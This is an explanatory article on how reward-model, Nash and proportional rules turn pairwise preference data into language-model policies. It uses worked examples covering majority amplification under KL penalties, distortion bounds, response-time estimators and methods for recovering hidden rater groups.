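Researchers have studied three main rules for turning a table of preference probabilities into a policy. The reward rule fits a Bradley-Terry reward model and always gives the response with the highest score. The Nash rule selects a policy that no other policy beats on average. A proportional rule gives each group's favourite response a probability that reflects the group's size.

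These rules can produce different policies for the same people. In the table, "abc" means that a person ranks a first, b second and c last.

| Population | Reward rule | Nash rule | In proportion to first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% prefer a to b, 49% prefer b to a | always a | always a | 51% a, 49% b |
| 51% abc, 49% bca | always b | always a | 51% a, 49% b |
| 40% abc, 35% bca, 25% cab | always b | 50% a, 20% b, 30% c | 40% a, 35% b, 25% c |

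In the second population, 51% of people prefer a to everything else, but the other 49% rank it last. Nobody ranks b last. The reward rule picks b as a compromise, while the Nash rule always picks a, which gives the minority its least favourite response.

### Why a reward model counts average wins

Suppose that both responses in every training pair come from a policy π. Munos and colleagues differentiate the training objective with respect to the score of one response z. Up to a constant factor, the result is

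π(z) · [P(z ≻ π) − P_BT(z ≻ π)],

where P(z ≻ π) is the average chance that z beats a response drawn from π, and P_BT(z ≻ π) is the same average according to the fitted Bradley-Terry model. The derivative is zero at the best fit, so the two averages must be equal. The model can therefore be wrong about individual pairs while reproducing every response's average win rate.

Ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate in the fitted model. If π gives all responses equal probability, this is also the order given by the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives a response one point for every response they rank below it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove this equivalence for reward training without regularisation.

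In the second population, response a beats each rival 51% of the time. Response b beats response a 49% of the time and response c every time, an average of 74.5%, so b gets the highest score. If the developer leaves out c, b's average falls to 49% and the reward rule chooses a instead. The choice between a and b therefore depends on whether the data include a response that nobody ranks first.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, attribute this behaviour to the training loss and propose alternatives. One approximates the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats and ignores the margins, so it would pick response *a*. Their experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show whether people would prefer the resulting models.

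A more detailed reward model doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider the cycle in which each of three responses is preferred to the next with probability 2/3, which no set of scores can reproduce. A model misses real preferences if it can't distinguish the three responses, but distinguishing them still doesn't let it fit the cycle. In experiments on synthetic and real preference data, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

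The reward and Nash rules can differ even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example in which y₁, y₂ and y₃ have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2. If the developer can choose any policy, always giving y₂ is best under both rules. The rules differ if the policy must give y₁ twice as often as y₂, as might happen when it has to stay very close to an existing model. Giving y₁ two-thirds of the time and y₂ one-third has an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving y₃, so the reward rule favours the mixture. The Nash rule favours y₃, which beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. The high score of y₂ raises the mixture's average score more than it raises the mixture's chance of winning.

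### A policy that nothing beats

The preference for one policy over another, P(π ≻ π'), is the average of P(y ≻ y') when y comes from π and y' from π'. The Nash rule chooses

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π' of P(π ≻ π') ].

It picks the policy that does best against its own strongest opponent. If one response beats every other by a majority, the solution is to always give that response. Otherwise, the solution is a mixture of responses.

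Munos and colleagues illustrate this with a version of their three-type population in which the types are not quite equally common. The shares are 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2. With ε = 0.06, they are:

| Type | Share | Firm preference | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.273 | y₂ over y₁ | 50–50 |
| 2 | 0.363 | y₁ over y₃ | 50–50 |
| 3 | 0.363 | y₃ over y₂ | 50–50 |

Averaging over the types gives a cycle: y₂ beats y₁ with probability 0.637, y₁ beats y₃ with 0.682, and y₃ beats y₂ with 0.682.

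If a response's comparison with itself counts as 1/2, the average win rates are 0.515 for y₁, 0.485 for y₂ and 0.500 for y₃. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.06, −0.06 and 0, so the reward rule always gives y₁. The fitted model predicts that y₁ beats y₂ 53% of the time. The true figure is 36%, so a policy that always gave y₂ would beat this one 64% of the time.

To find the equilibrium, we take the amount by which each winning probability exceeds 1/2. These margins are 0.137 for y₂ over y₁, and 0.182 for each of the other two links. In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin of the pair that *doesn't* include it:

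- y₁: 0.182/0.5 ≈ 0.363
- y₂: 0.182/0.5 ≈ 0.363
- y₃: 0.137/0.5 ≈ 0.273

Every response wins exactly half of its comparisons against this mixture, so no policy can beat it.

Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture reflects the population's diversity better than always giving y₁. They also point out that the equilibrium mixture changes smoothly with ε, whereas the reward rule jumps from always giving y₁ to always giving y₂ when ε moves from just above 0 to just below it.

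The mixture includes every type's favourite, but not in proportion to the size of each type. Type 1 is the smallest group, yet its favourite, y₂, gets 36.3%, more than the 27.3% for y₃, the favourite of the larger type 3. The smoothness also depends on the cycle. Kim and colleagues note that with only two responses, a change from 49% to 51% support switches both the reward rule and the Nash rule from never giving a response to always giving it.

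Under the Nash rule, a response can be chosen less often after it becomes more popular. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.6. The equilibrium chooses each response a third of the time. If more people come to prefer a to b, raising that probability to 0.7, the share of a falls to 25% and the share of c rises to 50%. The policy has to choose c more often to remain unbeaten, because c beats a. Kim and colleagues list this lack of monotonicity as a weakness that the reward rule doesn't share.

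Mixing is also a drawback if users expect the same answer each time. Pásztor and colleagues propose a leader that gives a response and a follower that tries to improve on it. Suppose a user wants one of the responses in a three-way cycle with equal thirds, and can ask again. Two independent draws from the Nash mixture include that response 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. With a follower that always moves to the response that beats the last one, the figures are 67% and 100%. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that refinement is more naturally described as moving from a given response to a preferred one than as two players moving at once.

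Experiments suggest that the Nash rule works in practice, though they used automatic judges rather than people. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger language model, PaLM 2, compare the summaries. Their best Nash model beat a reward-trained model 59.8% of the time, but a version trained only against itself beat the reward-trained model just 48.9% of the time. Another version, trained only to beat the starting model, did so 94.3% of the time but lost to the reward-trained model in 85% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that the reward and Nash methods relied on different learned models, so the comparison can't establish which rule is better. Pásztor and colleagues found a similar result in a small language model, where a Nash method beat a reward method 60.7% of the time.

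### What antisymmetry contributes to the game

We can describe the Nash rule as a game. Player 1 chooses π, Player 2 chooses π', and a random rater compares a response from each. Averaging the antisymmetry equation over the responses gives

P(π ≻ π') + P(π' ≻ π) = 1.

Whatever one player gains, the other loses, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and the same payoffs. Liu and colleagues derive several properties from this. Setting π' = π shows that any policy is preferred to itself with probability exactly 1/2. And if (π, π') is an equilibrium, so are (π, π) and (π', π'), so one policy can play both sides in equilibrium.

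The value of the game, meaning the payoff v that Player 1 can guarantee, is also 1/2. Player 2 faces the same problem, so Player 2 can also guarantee v. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the two guarantees in a constant-sum game add up to the total payoff, so 2v = 1.

This simplifies training because the developer needs only one model, whose responses are compared with others from the same model or from a blend of its current and original versions. The value of 1/2 is also a useful test, because a policy that wins less than half the time against some opponent can't be an equilibrium.

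Suppose the developer uses raw probabilities from a judge with an order effect, and Player 1's response always comes first. If coming first adds the same amount c to every probability, including comparisons of a response with itself, Player 1's payoff becomes P(π ≻ π') + c. The value rises to 1/2 + c, but the equilibrium stays the same because adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

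An advantage that varies between pairs is more harmful. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.55 after symmetrising, and coming first adds 0.10 when the responses differ but nothing when they are identical. Player 1's payoffs are:

| Player 1 gives | Player 2 gives a | Player 2 gives b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| b | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Player 1 now does best by giving a different response from Player 2. In equilibrium, Player 1 gives a 25% of the time and b 75% of the time, Player 2 does the reverse, and the value of the game is about 0.54. Because these strategies differ, no single policy can be the equilibrium strategy for both players. With symmetrised probabilities, both players would always give a, so the order effect has led Player 1 to give b, the less popular response, most of the time.

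Real order effects vary between pairs and prompts, as the swap tests on LLM judges showed, so developers should symmetrise before looking for an equilibrium. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) raises a related concern about Smith consistency, which requires a policy to give only responses from the smallest set whose members all beat every response outside it. Game-based methods guarantee Smith consistency only if the preference model satisfies certain antisymmetry conditions, which several current models aren't guaranteed to satisfy.

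### Giving groups weight by size

The simplest proportional rule is to pick a person at random and give that person's favourite response. Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship. In the inflation example, it would give the short answer 70% of the time and the long one 30%.

The argument for choosing responses with the probability is fairness to minorities. Under the reward and Nash rules, the 30 people who prefer the long answer never get it. Kim and colleagues express this concern as two requirements. First, if a share w of the population ranks a response first, the policy should give that response with probability at least α · w, for some positive α. Second, a group that makes up a share w of the population and misreports its preferences should not be able to raise the probability of its favourite response above γ₁ · w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1, so that only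 a group containing everyone can make its favourite certain. The reward and Nash rules fail both requirements.

The case against the proportional policy is that it often gives people the response they like less. If users resemble the raters, a policy that always gives the short answer satisfies 70% of them, while the proportional policy satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. The minority gains, but the majority loses more in total. Proportionality also makes little sense for factual questions. If 30% of raters prefer a false explanation of inflation, nobody benefits from a model that gives it 30% of the time.

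In practice, we also can't always work out from the pairwise probabilities how many people rank each response first, because populations with different favourites can produce the same probabilities. The two earlier populations, in which every pair split 50–50, are an example. But everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each of its rivals, so the share of such people can't exceed the response's lowest probability of being preferred to any one rival. In the 40–35–25 population, these limits are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. They add up to 1, as the shares themselves must, so each share equals its limit.

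Kim and colleagues use the probabilities to work out which shares are possible, then build a policy close to those shares. A setting in their method moves the policy towards the response that beats all others, if there is one. The method accounts only for first choices, so in the 51–49 population with three responses it does not favour b for being acceptable to everyone.

### How training can exaggerate a majority

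In practice, reward training rarely follows the pure reward rule. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the language model before this stage of training. They maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is a measure of how far the policy π is from the reference π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). For two responses, this means

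odds under the policy = (odds under the reference) × (odds among raters)^(1/β).

In the inflation example, 70% of raters prefer the short answer, so the odds in its favour are 7 to 3. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the short one 70% of the time at β = 1, 84% at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. If the reference model gives the long answer nine times out of ten, the trained model gives the short one only 21% of the time at β = 1.

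Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where the model virtually ignores minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better data won't prevent it. To prevent it, they replace the penalty with a bonus for varied output, based on the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so it gives the short answer exactly 70% of the time.

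They tested a variant of this method on two language models. The gap between the language model's probabilities and those implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. However, a Bradley-Terry reward model may itself be inaccurate about people's preferences. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that Nash-style games can't match preferences exactly either, if the payoffs are a smooth function of the preference probabilities.

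Matching also has the weakness of proportional rules. It still gives the minority's response some of the time, but not specifically to the people who want it.

### What a vote leaves out

The main objection to all three rules is that a preference probability doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer a response. Suppose 60 raters would each gain 1 unit more from y than from y', and 40 would each gain 5 units more from y' than from y. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, P(y ≻ y' | x) = 0.6. The reward and Nash rules both pick y, for a total gain of 60, although picking y' would have produced a gain of 200.

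The reward model doesn't correct this, although its scores look like measures of benefit. It scores y higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, a difference that depends only on the share of people who chose y.

The standard reply is that nobody knows how to compare the 1 and the 5, because the numbers belong to different people and choices alone don't put them on a common scale. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. In 1977, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers traced this result to the assumption that utilities can't be compared between people, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026). Given that difficulty, one vote each is defensible. It treats people as equals and gives them no reason to exaggerate.

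This reply is strongest on contested questions of value, where we may not want people with more intense feelings to have more influence. It is weaker when we can tell who has more at stake without measuring how strongly anyone feels. If 60 people slightly prefer a recipe's chatty tone and 40 have an allergy that the recipe ignores, the 40 clearly have more to lose.

Votes carry some information about strength of preference if people waver, but less the more decisive people are. Suppose a person who gains u from a response picks it with probability σ(k · u), where k measures decisiveness. At k = 1, the 60 raters with a weak preference pick y 73% of the time, and the 40 with a strong preference almost never do. The preference probability for y is then 0.44, so the reward and Nash rules pick y', which produces the larger total. At k = 2 the probability is 0.53, and both rules pick y again.

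Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this model in general. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the trained policy. For large k, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is about k/2, and the Nash rule achieves it. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about k. If training also penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with k or be unbounded, depending on which pairs the developer sampled.

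This is a good argument for the Nash rule if the aim is to protect average utility against the worst case. It doesn't show that the Nash rule gives higher utility for typical populations. In the 60–40 example at k = 2, the Nash rule and the reward rule pick the same response.

### Recovering strength from response times

Echenique and colleagues propose measuring how long each rater takes to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person's evidence builds up randomly, with an average drift towards the option they prefer. The person decides when the evidence reaches a boundary, +b for one option or −b for the other. A stronger preference means a faster drift and so a quicker decision. If we ignore the decision times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, with k = 2b.

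At b = 1, the 60 raters in our example would take 0.76 time units on average, and the other 40 would take 0.20. The true average advantage of y is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. A Bradley-Terry estimate from the choices alone gives +0.06, which has the wrong sign, and adding more raters won't correct it.

The proposed estimator multiplies each choice, coded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on the response time. The weights make the expected result for each person equal that person's drift, so averaging over people gives the average strength of preference. The method estimates b from the same response times. It needs only one answer per person and no information about their identity.

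In simulations, the error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the error of the choice-only method levelled off. The test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preferences had a similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. The choice-only method was also close, levelling off at 0.993 to 0.994.

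Comparing chatbot responses would be a harder test. Reading two long answers takes far longer than comparing two sums of money, and a quick reader may not care more than a slow one. The model can allow for time spent on things other than deciding, but that time would vary with each text and each person. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary b, so it still relies on the disputed comparison between people. If cautious people have a higher boundary, they will take longer at the same strength of preference, and the method will understate how much they care. Most preference datasets don't record response times, though collecting them would cost very little.

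### Recovering groups that nobody labelled

Other researchers try to identify the groups whose preferences are averaged. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is not available to the learning system, such as who the rater is or what their goal is. They showed that ordinary reward training averages over hidden context as a Borda count does. Their alternative gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one, so developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that people may disagree.

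Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate distribution of scores for each response doesn't show which scores came from the same person. Suppose half of one population scores a at 1 and b at 0, and the other half does the reverse. In a second population, half scores both at 1 and half scores both at 0. Each response has the same distribution of scores in both populations. But a conversation that includes both a and b gives everyone in the first population a response they score at 1, while half of the second population gets none. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this matters less when a model gives a single response than when it takes a series of actions.

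Their method learns a set of reward functions. It starts with many random candidates and goes through the recorded preferences in random order. At each preference, it discards the candidates that get it wrong, unless all of them do. Repeating this with new orders and small random changes produces candidates that fit different combinations of preferences. If raters make no mistakes, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, meaning here that it satisfies a combination of preferences that no other policy satisfies in full. Real raters make mistakes, and the method could treat a careless answer as the view of a separate group, so it is safest where repeat ratings have shown that the disagreement persists.

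A developer with a set of reward functions still needs a way to choose a response. The developer can match each user to one of the functions after seeing a few of the user's choices, which gives minorities what they want without making responses worse for anyone else. For a new user, or for a response that everyone will see, the developer has to decide how much weight each group gets.
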